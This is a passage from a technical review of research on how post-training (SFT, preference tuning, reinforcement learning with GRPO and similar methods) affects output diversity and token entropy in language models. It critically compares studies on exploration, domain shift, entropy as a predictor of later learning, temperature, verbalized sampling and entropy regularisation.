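*Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) shows that GPT-4 failed to explore with one prompt but succeeded with another. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) likewise found that models often committed early to a worse option when the prompt did not tell them to explore. Failure with a single prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot explore.

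Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, compared a model before and after training on bandit problems. They started from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, so the comparison shows the effect of further training on a tuned model. One of their teachers was the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average reward so far and picks the highest total. Each player made 300 choices among five options in each of 64 runs:

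| Player | Choices of the best option | Runs that never chose it again from choice 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 63% | 0 |
| SFT on UCB's choices | 81% | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning on the game's rewards | 80% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning for matching UCB | 86% | 6 |
| UCB itself | 81% | 3 |

Training made the model much better on average but more likely to abandon the best option for good. The difference between six runs and UCB's three could easily be chance, but the model's written reasoning points to a real flaw. With *C* as a constant, *t* as the number of choices so far and *N* as the number of times the player has tried an option, the two bonuses are

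$$\text{UCB: } C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}}\qquad\text{Trained model: } C\sqrt{\frac{\ln (N+1)}{N}}$$

If *C* is 0.5 and the player has tried an option twice, UCB's bonus for that option grows from 0.70 at choice 50 to 0.84 at choice 300, so UCB eventually tries a neglected option again. The trained model's bonus stays at 0.37 while it ignores the option. Both formulas are deterministic. Like the teacher who switches strategies after three failures, UCB can keep exploring with zero entropy, so the trained model's weakness comes from its formula.

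Reinforcement learning can also make a model explore more within a single attempt. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports this in a coding agent, even though its starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions. The training rewarded more thorough work, with longer thinking, more tool use and more attempted fixes. A language model judge preferred the trained agent's work in 25 of 30 comparisons on the same tasks. These results provide little evidence about how much separate attempts differ.

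*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) compared base and tuned checkpoints of Qwen3 1.7B by adding a search procedure to training to make the model explore more. Accuracy stayed near the ordinary level when training started from the tuned checkpoint but clearly fell when it started from the base model. The experiment does not show which checkpoint explores better without the added search.

### Moving to a new domain

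No published study appears to show that the models that narrow most also adapt worst, unless the measure of adaptation itself penalises narrowness. One study of preference tuning found something close to the opposite. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained base models to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. A language model judge compared each summary with one written by a person. The table shows how often it preferred the model's summary, for Llama 3.1 8B, along with the average embedding distance between summaries of the same text:

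| Training | Embedding distance | Preferred on Reddit | Preferred on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 0.46 | 60% | 36% |
| SFT and DPO on Reddit | 0.24 | 90% | 58% |
| SFT and DPO on a larger model's news summaries | 0.07–0.08 | 96% | 79% |
| SFT and GRPO on a larger model's news summaries | 0.25 | 87% | 80% |

DPO on Reddit data produced a model with less varied output than SFT alone, but it scored much higher on news. Its score fell 32 points from Reddit to news, compared with 24 for SFT alone. Karouzos and colleagues treat this larger drop as a sign that DPO specialises too much in its training domain. However, the comparison can be misleading, because the drop also grows when a model improves on its training domain. GRPO on Reddit data dropped only 4 points, but its news score of 59% was practically the same as DPO's.

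The narrowest models did best on news because they had trained on news. When the larger model supplied summaries of Reddit posts instead, the DPO model scored only 63% on news. These results show that a model with narrow outputs can do well in a new domain, but not that it can adapt to one unaided. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both models learned from the same news summaries. The GRPO model's outputs were about three times as varied as the other model's, and the two scored almost the same.

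The judge evaluated one summary at a time, so it could not detect repetition across summaries. About 10% of the summaries from models trained on the larger model's output followed a single template that began "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of those written by people. The larger model used the template at nearly the same rate, so the models trained on its output probably learned the template from it.

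The judge also missed some failures to adapt. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on answers to engineering questions and tested them on cooking. When asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour, one model focused on how they soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires. The ordinary judge tended to rate such answers as helpful. When the researchers told a second judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for a cooking forum, the DPO model's score fell from 61% to 58%, while the score of a model trained on a larger model's cooking answers rose from 76% to 79%.

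## Forecasts: whether low entropy predicts poor later learning

Finding out how much a model would gain from further training can take days. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of its reinforcement learning runs took five days. A measurement that forecast the result would save much of that time. Token entropy is a plausible candidate because it takes little compute to measure and a model learns little in reinforcement learning from samples that are nearly identical.

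### A curve linking entropy and accuracy

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They ran RLVR on 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using mathematics and programming problems, without trying to keep entropy up. In every run, entropy fell steeply and then slowly approached zero, while accuracy rose steeply and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

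A simple curve with two constants fitted the relation closely:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

Here *R* is accuracy on test problems, *H* is the average token entropy on training problems, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.7, accuracy is 16% at an entropy of 1 nat, 37% at 0.5 nats and 48% at 0.1 nats. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the curve ends at *b* − *a* (50% in this example), which Cui and colleagues regard as the ceiling for the run.

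They also fitted the curve to the first 36 steps for the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three reinforcement learning algorithms gave the same curve for one model. The curve's constants changed smoothly with model size, so experiments on small models might help forecast the results of larger ones.

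Within a run, low entropy went with high accuracy, so it did not indicate a worse model. At most, it indicated that more training in that run would improve accuracy little. A developer could learn much the same from accuracy, which had also levelled off. Both quantities change quickly at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve would connect them even if neither affected the other. Showing that entropy adds information would require a forecast based on it to be more accurate than one that extends the accuracy curve.

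Cui and colleagues explain the fall in entropy with an approximate formula for a single training step:

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(y),\;\pi(y)A(y)\big)$$

Here π(*y*) is the probability of an option *y*, *A*(*y*) is its advantage (how far its reward exceeds the average) and η is the step size. Suppose a model chooses one option 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.33 nats. Entropy falls to 0.20 nats if the common option earns the reward and rises to 95%, but grows to 0.50 nats if the rare option earns it and rises to 20%. Entropy therefore falls fastest when the model already gives the right answers high probability, so a steep early fall may partly reflect a good starting model.

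The ceiling also holds only while the training method stays the same. Cui and colleagues got better results when they restricted the updates that reduce entropy most. They caution that the relation may not always hold, because other researchers have seen different patterns with other models and with training data the model did not generate.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to a conflict in the research. Some teams try to prevent entropy collapse because they believe it stops a model from improving, while others have deliberately reduced entropy and seen performance rise. In *No Free Lunch* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reduced entropy by rewarding models for confidence, without checking their answers. Base models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below their starting level. Instruction-tuned models, which began with lower entropy, gained little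 or got worse.

The team attributes this difference to the starting entropy, but the experiment does not show that a low-entropy model would fail to learn from a reward for correct answers. The training rewarded models for reducing their entropy, so a model that started with little entropy had little reward left to gain. Much of the base models' early gain also came from following instructions better, which the tuned models could already do.

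### Better predictors than accuracy

Kang and colleagues looked for measurements after SFT that would predict accuracy after RLVR. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy after SFT was an unreliable predictor. In one set of experiments with Llama 3 8B, it explained only 43% of the variation in final accuracy. Models trained for eight passes over the same examples did better after SFT than models trained for two, but worse after RLVR. Training on the shortest solutions also raised accuracy quickly during SFT but led to smaller gains from RLVR.

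Two other measurements did better. One was pass@64. The other was generalisation loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts worked solutions that it did not train on, and which rises when the model starts to memorise its examples. The table shows how well each measurement ranked the models by their final accuracy, where 1 is a perfect ranking:

| What differed in SFT | Model | Accuracy | Pass@64 | Generalisation loss |
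|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.94 | Not usable |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | 0.98 | Not usable |

(Generalisation loss is not usable in the last two rows because the models learned from different kinds of examples, so no single set of unseen solutions would be fair to all of them.)

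Predicting scores was harder than predicting their order. When the number of examples and passes varied, pass@64 explained 87% of the variation for Llama but only 57% for Mistral, with a wide margin of error. The starting models in the table had already been instruction-tuned. Kang and colleagues also trained a Qwen3 base model, but left it out of the main comparison because its final accuracy hardly depended on its SFT.

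These results support a limited version of the idea that variety predicts learning, since reinforcement learning can make rare correct answers more common. But pass@64 does not measure variety among wrong answers or among different routes to the same right answer. Kang and colleagues did not include entropy among their predictors, so we cannot tell from their study whether entropy would have worked as well.

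### When more fine-tuning made a worse learner

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, a 2026 workshop paper by Siddharth Aphale and Kelly Liu of Stanford University, tested whether entropy itself predicts later learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model for programming, on 5,000 problems with worked solutions from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They saved five versions of the model, called checkpoints, after between 1 and 5.8 epochs, then trained each one with the same 400 steps of GRPO. In this stage, the model generated eight answers per problem and received a reward only for programs that passed every test.

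The team repeated this with three random seeds. The table gives averages for 40 test problems, and "peak" means the highest average score at any point during reinforcement learning:

| Epochs of SFT | Entropy (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@64 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 93.2% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 90.1% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 90.7% | 67.1% |
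| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 90.2% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 89.7% | 48.1% |

A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest pass@1, as is common, would have picked the worst learner. Checking pass@64 would have helped little, since it fell by only 3.5 points across the five checkpoints. The heavily trained model could still solve nearly as many problems at least once, but reinforcement learning did not build on that ability. The model's score peaked at step 50, when it was first tested, while the score of the most lightly trained model kept rising until step 250.

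### Why identical outcomes teach nothing

Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to how GRPO scores each answer against its group's average, which gives no training signal when all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong.

With rewards of 1 and 0, a group in which a share *q* of the answers is right has a reward variance of *q*(1 − *q*). Suppose the model solves the problem with probability *p* on each attempt and the group has *g* answers. The average of *q* is *p*, and the average of *q*² is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*g*. Subtracting the second from the first gives the expected variance:

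$$\mathbb{E}[\text{variance}]=p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

The chance that all the answers get the same reward is (1 − *p*)ᵍ + *p*ᵍ. For groups of eight, the two formulas give:

| Success rate | Expected variance | Groups that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.219 | 0.8% |
| 18.7% | 0.133 | 19% |
| 8.3% | 0.067 | 50% |
| 2% | 0.017 | 85% |

Aphale and Liu set their danger threshold at 8.3%, the level at which half of the groups provide no learning signal. In one run, the model with 5.8 epochs of SFT started at 18.7%, fell to 8.5% by step 50 and reached 2.0% by step 200, when 85% of its groups would have provided no learning signal.

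This explains why a model struggles to recover once its accuracy has fallen so far, but not why the accuracy fell. At the start, about four in five groups should still have been informative. A missing signal would also leave accuracy roughly unchanged, but here it fell by more than half in 50 steps. Aphale and Liu say that low entropy made the answers nearly identical and drove accuracy towards zero. Repeating an answer can make all attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, but it does not lower the average success rate. They also mention momentum in the optimiser and weight decay, a routine shrinking of the model's weights, as causes of further decline, but did not test either.

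Models with the same average accuracy can also differ in how much they can learn. A model that solves every problem 20% of the time has an expected variance of 0.14, and only 17% of its groups give it nothing to learn from. A model that always solves one-fifth of the problems and never solves the rest has the same accuracy but learns nothing from any group. The same is true of a model that gives one fixed answer to each problem, so extreme narrowing does block this kind of learning. But a model learns no more from a group of eight different wrong answers than from a group that repeats one wrong answer eight times.

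*Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a failure of this sort in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov, one of the methods that Cui and colleagues designed to slow the loss of entropy. The model's accuracy on a mathematics test dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000, as its answers grew to the length limit. The share of answers with a final result in the required form fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every attempt failed, most updates around that time carried no signal from differences in reward.

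*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a more direct theoretical link: a model's entropy limits the size of its updates when nothing controls entropy during training. This limit would make a model with very low entropy learn slowly. It does not give developers the forecast they need, which is how much a model will learn while its entropy is still well above zero.

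### A second model without the failure

Aphale and Liu repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, using the same recipe and again three seeds:

| Epochs of SFT | Entropy (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.399 | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| 1.9 | 0.274 | 38.3% | 89.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.285 | 41.3% | 88.1% |
| 5.8 | 0.185 | 41.3% | 88.8% |

Entropy fell by more than half, yet every checkpoint learned well. The checkpoint with the highest entropy had the lowest peak, although all four peaks were within three points of each other. This goes against the paper's general claim that, within a series of checkpoints, those with lower entropy before reinforcement learning do worse after it.

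According to the paper, DeepSeek was safe because its accuracy was at least four times the danger line. That fits the formula, but the line does not separate good learners from bad ones within the Qwen series. All five Qwen checkpoints also started above the line, at 1.8 to 2.3 times its level, and the worst learner started highest.

### What entropy adds to simpler measurements

Across the 15 Qwen runs, entropy before reinforcement learning had a rank correlation of 0.69 with peak pass@10, adjusted for differences between seeds. Pass@1 predicted peak pass@10 at least as well, with a correlation of −0.75. Entropy at step 10 of reinforcement learning had the strongest correlation, 0.82, but a developer has to start the run to measure it.

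These results don't show that entropy predicts learning in general, because the 15 runs come from one base model, one set of examples and five lengths of SFT. Anything that changes steadily with more SFT will correlate with the result. The number of epochs ranks the five average results perfectly, while entropy misranks the checkpoint at 3.8 epochs, which had the second-highest entropy but the second-worst result. A marker should add information beyond simpler measurements such as training length, which a developer already knows. A better test would compare models with the same amount of SFT and similar accuracy but different entropy.

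The entropy measurement was also very narrow. Aphale and Liu took it only at the first token of the answer and averaged it over 40 problems. A model can begin almost every program with the same token and still write many different programs. The study did not examine preference tuning either, so its results may not carry over to models trained on human judgments.

Aphale and Liu give a condition under which entropy should be a valid warning. They imagine that one option leads to a correct answer, with probability *p*, and that the remaining probability is spread over wrong options in fixed proportions. If *H*ᵣ is the entropy among the wrong options, total entropy rises with *p* as long as

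$$H_r<\log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

A low reading would then indicate a low success rate, and therefore a risk that whole groups will fail. In both series of checkpoints, however, entropy generally fell as accuracy rose, the opposite of what this argument implies. The measured entropy is also too low to fit the argument. With *p* at 18.7%, the choice between right and wrong alone would contribute 0.48 nats, four times the entropy that the team measured. The team describes the condition as an analogy and does not claim that one token decides whether a program works, but an analogy gives little support to the measurement.

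They proposed treating any checkpoint with entropy below 0.18 nats as high risk. In the seed they used to set this threshold, the test flagged the checkpoints at 1.9, 2.9 and 5.8 epochs but missed the one at 3.8. They also proposed stopping a run if entropy fell by more than half between steps 10 and 150, which would save 62.5% of the planned training steps. This rule flagged 2.9 and 5.8 epochs and also missed 3.8. They recommended the checkpoint at 1.9 epochs, even though their first test had flagged it as high risk.

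They chose it because of a more thorough evaluation, with 128 answers per problem in place of the 20 used during training:

| Epochs of SFT | Pass@10 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 66.3% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 66.0% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 65.5% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 67.5% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 70.0% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

By this evaluation, every checkpoint was worse after reinforcement learning than before it. The gap between the lightest and heaviest SFT shrinks from 32.5 points to 4.4, and the most heavily trained model's final score was higher than its supposed peak. Extra answers make an estimate of pass@10 more precise but do not raise it on average, so the two evaluations must have differed in some other way. Results still tended to be worse after longer SFT, but the damage may have been much smaller than the peak scores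 suggest.

### Adding entropy without adding useful variety

If low entropy caused the poor learning, raising it before reinforcement learning should help. Aphale and Liu tried this with label smoothing, a change to SFT that gives most of the target probability to the correct next token and spreads the rest evenly over the whole vocabulary. They spread 10% in this way and applied the method to the checkpoint at 5.8 epochs, using one seed:

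| Version | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 18.7% | 52.7% |
| SFT with label smoothing | 60.0% | 21.4% |

The smoothed model had the highest entropy in the study and was the worst learner. Aphale and Liu conclude that entropy is necessary for learning but not sufficient, because smoothing gives probability to nonsensical tokens as well as plausible alternatives. The distinction is reasonable, since a program containing a random word seldom works and offers no new method to learn from.

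Their explanation also says that smoothing lowers the chance of a correct answer, but pass@1 had more than tripled. At a success rate of 60%, fewer than 2% of groups would provide no training signal if all the problems were equally hard, so the formula predicts a strong signal. Pass@10 can never be lower than pass@1, so it must have started at 60% or above, and the model must have lost most of its ability before the first test at step 50. Unstable training or a measurement error could explain this better than a lack of variety. With only one run, it is hard to draw any conclusion about entropy.

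Aphale and Liu also tried a KL penalty, again with one seed and at a single strength. It lowered the peak from 82.4% to 68.4% after light SFT and from 52.7% to 46.1% after heavy SFT. Some other method might still restore an overtrained model, and they acknowledge that doing so would be stronger evidence that entropy collapse causes the failure.

### Entropy over the course of training

Entropy measured before training may matter less than what happens to it during training. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that a model's final entropy is less informative than the path entropy took to reach it. A model that narrows early has few alternatives to try for most of its training, while one that narrows only at the end has already explored more widely. In their experiments, entropy differences that appeared only in the last steps had little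 effect on accuracy.

Researchers trained Qwen3 models with several algorithms on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a test in which models write code to carry out tasks in everyday apps. For each checkpoint, they added up the entropy at every training step so far. Checkpoints with a higher total tended to be more accurate. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the total can only grow during training and accuracy usually grows too. Comparing checkpoints from the same training step would remove this problem.

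Comparing algorithms gives a mixed picture. The table shows average scores over three runs for the model with 32 billion parameters, with the change in entropy between the start of training and the best checkpoint. REPO-R and ADAPO are the team's own methods for controlling entropy:

| Algorithm | AppWorld, harder tasks | Change in entropy | AIME 2024 | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 61% | −36% | 53% | +28% |
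| GRPO | 46% | −57% | 51% | +40% |
| REPO-R | 54% | +7% | 49% | +117% |
| ADAPO | 58% | +102% | 46% | +198% |
| DAPO | 52% | +298% | 43% | +519% |

On AppWorld, the algorithm that lost the most entropy did worst, as the theory predicts, but the best one also lost more than a third of its entropy. On the AIME problems, the more an algorithm increased entropy, the lower it scored, which is the opposite of what a simple preference for entropy would predict. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's developers had already trained it heavily for such problems, which would leave little to discover by exploring.

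In their most relevant experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on one of the two tasks and then on the other. Models first trained with GRPO, which lost much of their entropy, learned the second task much less well than those first trained with DAPO or REPO-R. The result held in both task orders and over three seeds. This is closer to a test of trainability than any comparison within a single run. However, each model appears to have kept the same algorithm for the second task, and GRPO did worse than DAPO on AppWorld even without earlier training on mathematics. Using one algorithm to train all the models on the second task would show how much of the difference came from lost entropy.

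Petrenko and colleagues also found that rounding can make entropy collapse. Common training software stores a model's outputs in 16 bits, and the small rounding errors make the algorithm more likely to block increases in the probability of rare tokens. Rounding affected this blocking for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. Yet when the team removed the rounding and switched to a more precise number format, entropy under DAPO rose during training instead of collapsing. Two developers using the same algorithm and data could therefore see opposite entropy trends because their software differs.

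Too much entropy can also do harm. GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of a token, and *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied those limits to raise or lower entropy. Average results in mathematics were better when entropy stayed in a stable range than when it collapsed or grew out of control. A very random model seldom produces a coherent solution, so it has few successes to learn from.

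A collapse in entropy to near zero does not always ruin a training run. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports low-entropy runs in which the model was settling on better answers, and a run in which entropy stayed high while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. It advises developers to read entropy alongside scores on problems kept out of training.

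## Interventions: changing or restoring output diversity

Researchers have to change output diversity and measure the effects to learn whether losing it does harm. If a prompt alone restores variety, the tuned model must still have been able to produce the alternatives, because prompting doesn't change its weights. If training that keeps entropy high produces a better model than otherwise identical training, low entropy may contribute to worse results.

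### Raising the temperature

The easiest intervention is to sample at a higher temperature, which always raises token entropy. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) asked whether a higher temperature also helps a model produce more of the good answers. They distinguish precision, the share of a model's outputs that are acceptable, from recall, the share of acceptable outputs that the model covers. Recall does not rise when a model produces more gibberish, although entropy does.

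At most points in a text, only a small part of the vocabulary makes sense, yet a model gives every token some probability. Raising the temperature moves probability to sensible alternatives and to nonsense alike. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, of which ten are valid at each step. At a temperature of 1, one valid token has 90% of the probability, the other nine share 9.9%, and the 49,990 invalid tokens share 0.1%:

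| Temperature | Favoured token | Other valid tokens | Invalid tokens | 100-token texts with no invalid token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1.2 | 80% | 18% | 1.7% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 53% | 25% | 21% | Practically none |

A modest rise in temperature nearly doubles the share of valid alternatives but spoils four out of five texts. This is probably why text-davinci-002's stories turned to nonsense before they became varied.

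Verine and colleagues prove a general limit. For texts of *L* tokens and a vocabulary of *V*, recall at temperature *t* is at most

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{S}{V^{L}}\cdot e^{ZL/t}$$

where *S* is the number of acceptable texts and *Z* is the largest difference between the scores of any two tokens. The constant λ sets how much probability a text needs before it counts as covered. As *t* grows, the exponential shrinks towards 1, and the limit approaches a multiple of the share of all possible strings that make sense, which is minute. At moderate temperatures the limit is too loose to matter, and recall may rise before it falls.

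One study tested tuned Llama 3.1 models on 165 hard programming problems at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. It measured precision by pass@1 and recall by the difference between pass@100 and pass@1. In practice, as temperature rose, recall improved slightly or not at all before it declined.

Even a rise in this measure can mislead, because the difference grows when first attempts get worse. The team also fine-tuned Olmo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on simple programming problems. Raising its temperature from 1 to 1.6 increased recall from 37 to 47 points but lowered pass@1 from 42% to 20%. As a result, the chance of finding at least one working program in 100 attempts (pass@100, the sum of the two) fell from 79% to 67%.

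Verine and colleagues recommend training for coverage instead. One of their methods changes SFT so that unlikely tokens in the example answers count for more. At the setting they used most, a token the model gives a 1% probability counts about six times as much as one it gives 90%. This didn't help Olmo-1B on the programming problems, where pass@100 was 76%. It did help an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was already instruction-tuned, raising pass@100 from 48% to 52% with almost no loss in pass@1. In story writing, another of their methods raised Olmo-1B's recall from 8.9% to 12.6% at the same precision.

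### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt and leaves the weights and temperature alone. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, a user asks for five, with the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method along with the theory of typicality bias, reason that a model with little output variety gives the most typical reply to a prompt. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is a stock joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes contains several different ones.

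They also prove that such a reply can reproduce the base model's distribution, assuming that it lists every possible answer with the right probability. The proof shows that the format can express the distribution, but experiments are needed to find out whether real models give accurate lists.

In the main experiment, models continued poems, wrote stories and told jokes. They produced 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task, either separately or in groups of five. Diversity is the average embedding distance as a percentage, and a language model judge scored quality out of 100. The table gives diversity first, then quality:

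| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 / 61.9 | 22.2 / 59.3 | 30.0 / 84.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 / 61.2 | 29.6 / 56.9 | 58.8 / 82.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 / 61.0 | 34.7 / 56.5 | 62.5 / 82.8 |
| The same, after step-by-step thinking | 25.8 / 64.7 | 38.2 / 57.4 | 62.9 / 83.0 |

Verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as separate requests did, and average quality fell by at most 2.8 points. Some models had larger drops on poems, where quality fell from 48.7 to 41.5 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 68.6 to 63.7 for GPT-4.1, but stayed at 77.0 for OpenAI's o3. The method also uses more computation than generating a single answer, which matters to a user who wants only one.

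Asking for a plain list produced 59% of verbalized sampling's gain in diversity for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. Human raters scored pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For jokes, they also saw most of the gain with a plain list. Their average score was 1.83 for jokes requested separately, 2.93 for those from a plain list and 3.01 for those from verbalized sampling. For poems and stories, they saw most of the improvement only when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

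*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), the nearest thing to a replication, reported less favourable results. It compared verbalized sampling with a plain prompt that asked for all the answers to a set of simple questions. When models could give up to 100 answers, the plain prompt covered 92% of the possible answers with Llama 8B and 93% with GPT-4o. The original verbalized sampling prompt covered 89% and 78%, and a version closer to the researchers' own prompt, which still asked for probabilities, covered 94% and 87%. The researchers left the method out of their main experiments because it did no better than the plain prompt. Listing the answers to a simple question is a different task from writing poems, so these results do not contradict the earlier ones, but stating probabilities does not seem to help in general.

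Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling, which prompts a model to list several responses with their probabilities, recovered 66.8% of a base model's diversity and increased variety after each of SFT, RLHF and RLVR. Retraining, as in Spectrum Tuning, might have retaught the models what they had lost, but a prompt cannot do that, so much of the variety must have survived tuning. It matters little for this conclusion whether the list or the probabilities caused the increase. Not every prompt change reveals the surviving variety, and making Olmo 3 skip its reasoning restored little of it on most tasks.

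The 66.8% measures surviving knowledge only indirectly. A model that writes five jokes in one reply can use the earlier ones as context to avoid repeats, much as West and Potts's tuned models avoided repeats in lists of random numbers, so the list may be more varied than the model's own distribution. Embedding distance also does not measure whether the recovered answers match those the base model would have given.

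Comparing models with people is more informative, because human behavior gives the added variety a target to match. Zhang and colleagues had models play people being asked to donate to charity. At each turn, verbalized sampling produced several possible replies and the researchers picked one. The simulated donations came closer to those of the real participants, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on such conversations. The added variety therefore partly matched that of people, although the simulated replies remained harder to read than human ones.

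Varied outputs were also more useful for training other models. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each type of prompt, another model solved them, and the team fine-tuned small models on the solutions. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 40.7% on three mathematics tests before this training. Questions that GPT-4.1 had written one at a time lowered the average to 34.5%, while questions from plain lists raised it to 42.1% and questions from verbalized sampling raised it to 45.5%. The prompts may have changed the difficulty of the questions as well as their variety, so variety may not explain all of the difference.

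### Pushing entropy up or down during training

Prompting can reveal alternatives that survived training, but testing whether the model would have been better if training had never suppressed them requires changing the training itself. *PRISM* (2026), a training method unrelated to the prompt set of the same name, teaches a model to produce different kinds of answer on demand before reinforcement learning begins. The paper reports that this preserves diversity in mathematics and programming where starting from ordinary SFT leads to collapse. But preserving diversity is useful only if the model also improves in some other way.

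Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, looked for such improvements. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with GRPO on about 17,000 problems. To control entropy, they added a term to the training objective:

$$J(\pi)+\alpha H(\pi)$$

where *J* is the usual objective and *H* is the average token entropy. A positive α rewards the model for spreading its probabilities, and a negative α penalises it for doing so. The team compared values of 0.002, 0.001, 0 and −0.001 with the same starting model and problems. Entropy collapsed at 0 and collapsed further at −0.001. A value of 0.001 reduced the fall, while 0.002 eventually made entropy climb. The variety of wording in complete answers followed entropy closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.88.

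The team also found that, before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Ordinary GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. Lowering entropy made both changes larger, and raising it made them smaller. Jin and colleagues conclude that entropy collapse goes with overconfidence and poorer calibration. GRPO also raised confidence and narrowed the gap in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been post-trained.

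However, they measured average log-probability per token, not expected calibration error or AUROC. Part of the result is true almost by definition, because lower entropy means higher log-probabilities for the model's own answers. Higher confidence is also not necessarily overconfidence, because training had more than doubled the model's accuracy.

The gap between right and wrong answers can narrow without the model becoming worse at telling them apart, because log-probabilities cannot rise above zero and the two groups move closer together as both approach it. Suppose right answers average −0.30 and wrong ones −0.50, each with a standard deviation of 0.20. After training, the averages are −0.03 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The gap has shrunk to a tenth of its size, but if the values follow bell curves, a right answer still outranks a wrong one 76% of the time. Jin's figures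 establish that changing entropy changes confidence, but not that the model became worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Ma and colleagues measured this directly in mathematics and found only a small drop in AUROC.

To see whether accuracy depends on losing entropy, Jin and colleagues measured the model's entropy before training, 0.37 nats, and tried to keep it there. Whenever entropy fell below that level, the program increased the bonus, and otherwise it reduced it. Other runs learned only from answers that scored above their group's average, or only from those that scored below it:

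| Training | Final entropy (nats) | AIME 2024 | Five mathematics tests | Same tests, pass@64 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 10.0% | 20.4% | 68.4% | 3.6% | 22.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.02 | 31.4% | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% | 29.8% |
| GRPO with entropy held up | 0.31 | 34.0% | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% | 29.7% |
| Above-average answers only | 0.01 | 27.6% | 42.3% | 67.7% | 10.9% | 28.2% |
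| Below-average answers only | 0.88 | 29.8% | 42.7% | 73.5% | 3.6% | 33.7% |

A model trained with its entropy held near the starting level more than tripled its accuracy on AIME 2024. A model can therefore improve without losing entropy, so the curve that Cui and colleagues fitted does not describe a necessary trade-off. But maintaining entropy brought little benefit over ordinary GRPO. The model led by 2.6 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and by 0.4 points across the five mathematics tests. Its lead in pass@64 was 2.5 points, larger than the 0.4-point lead, as one would expect if higher entropy preserves some rare solutions.

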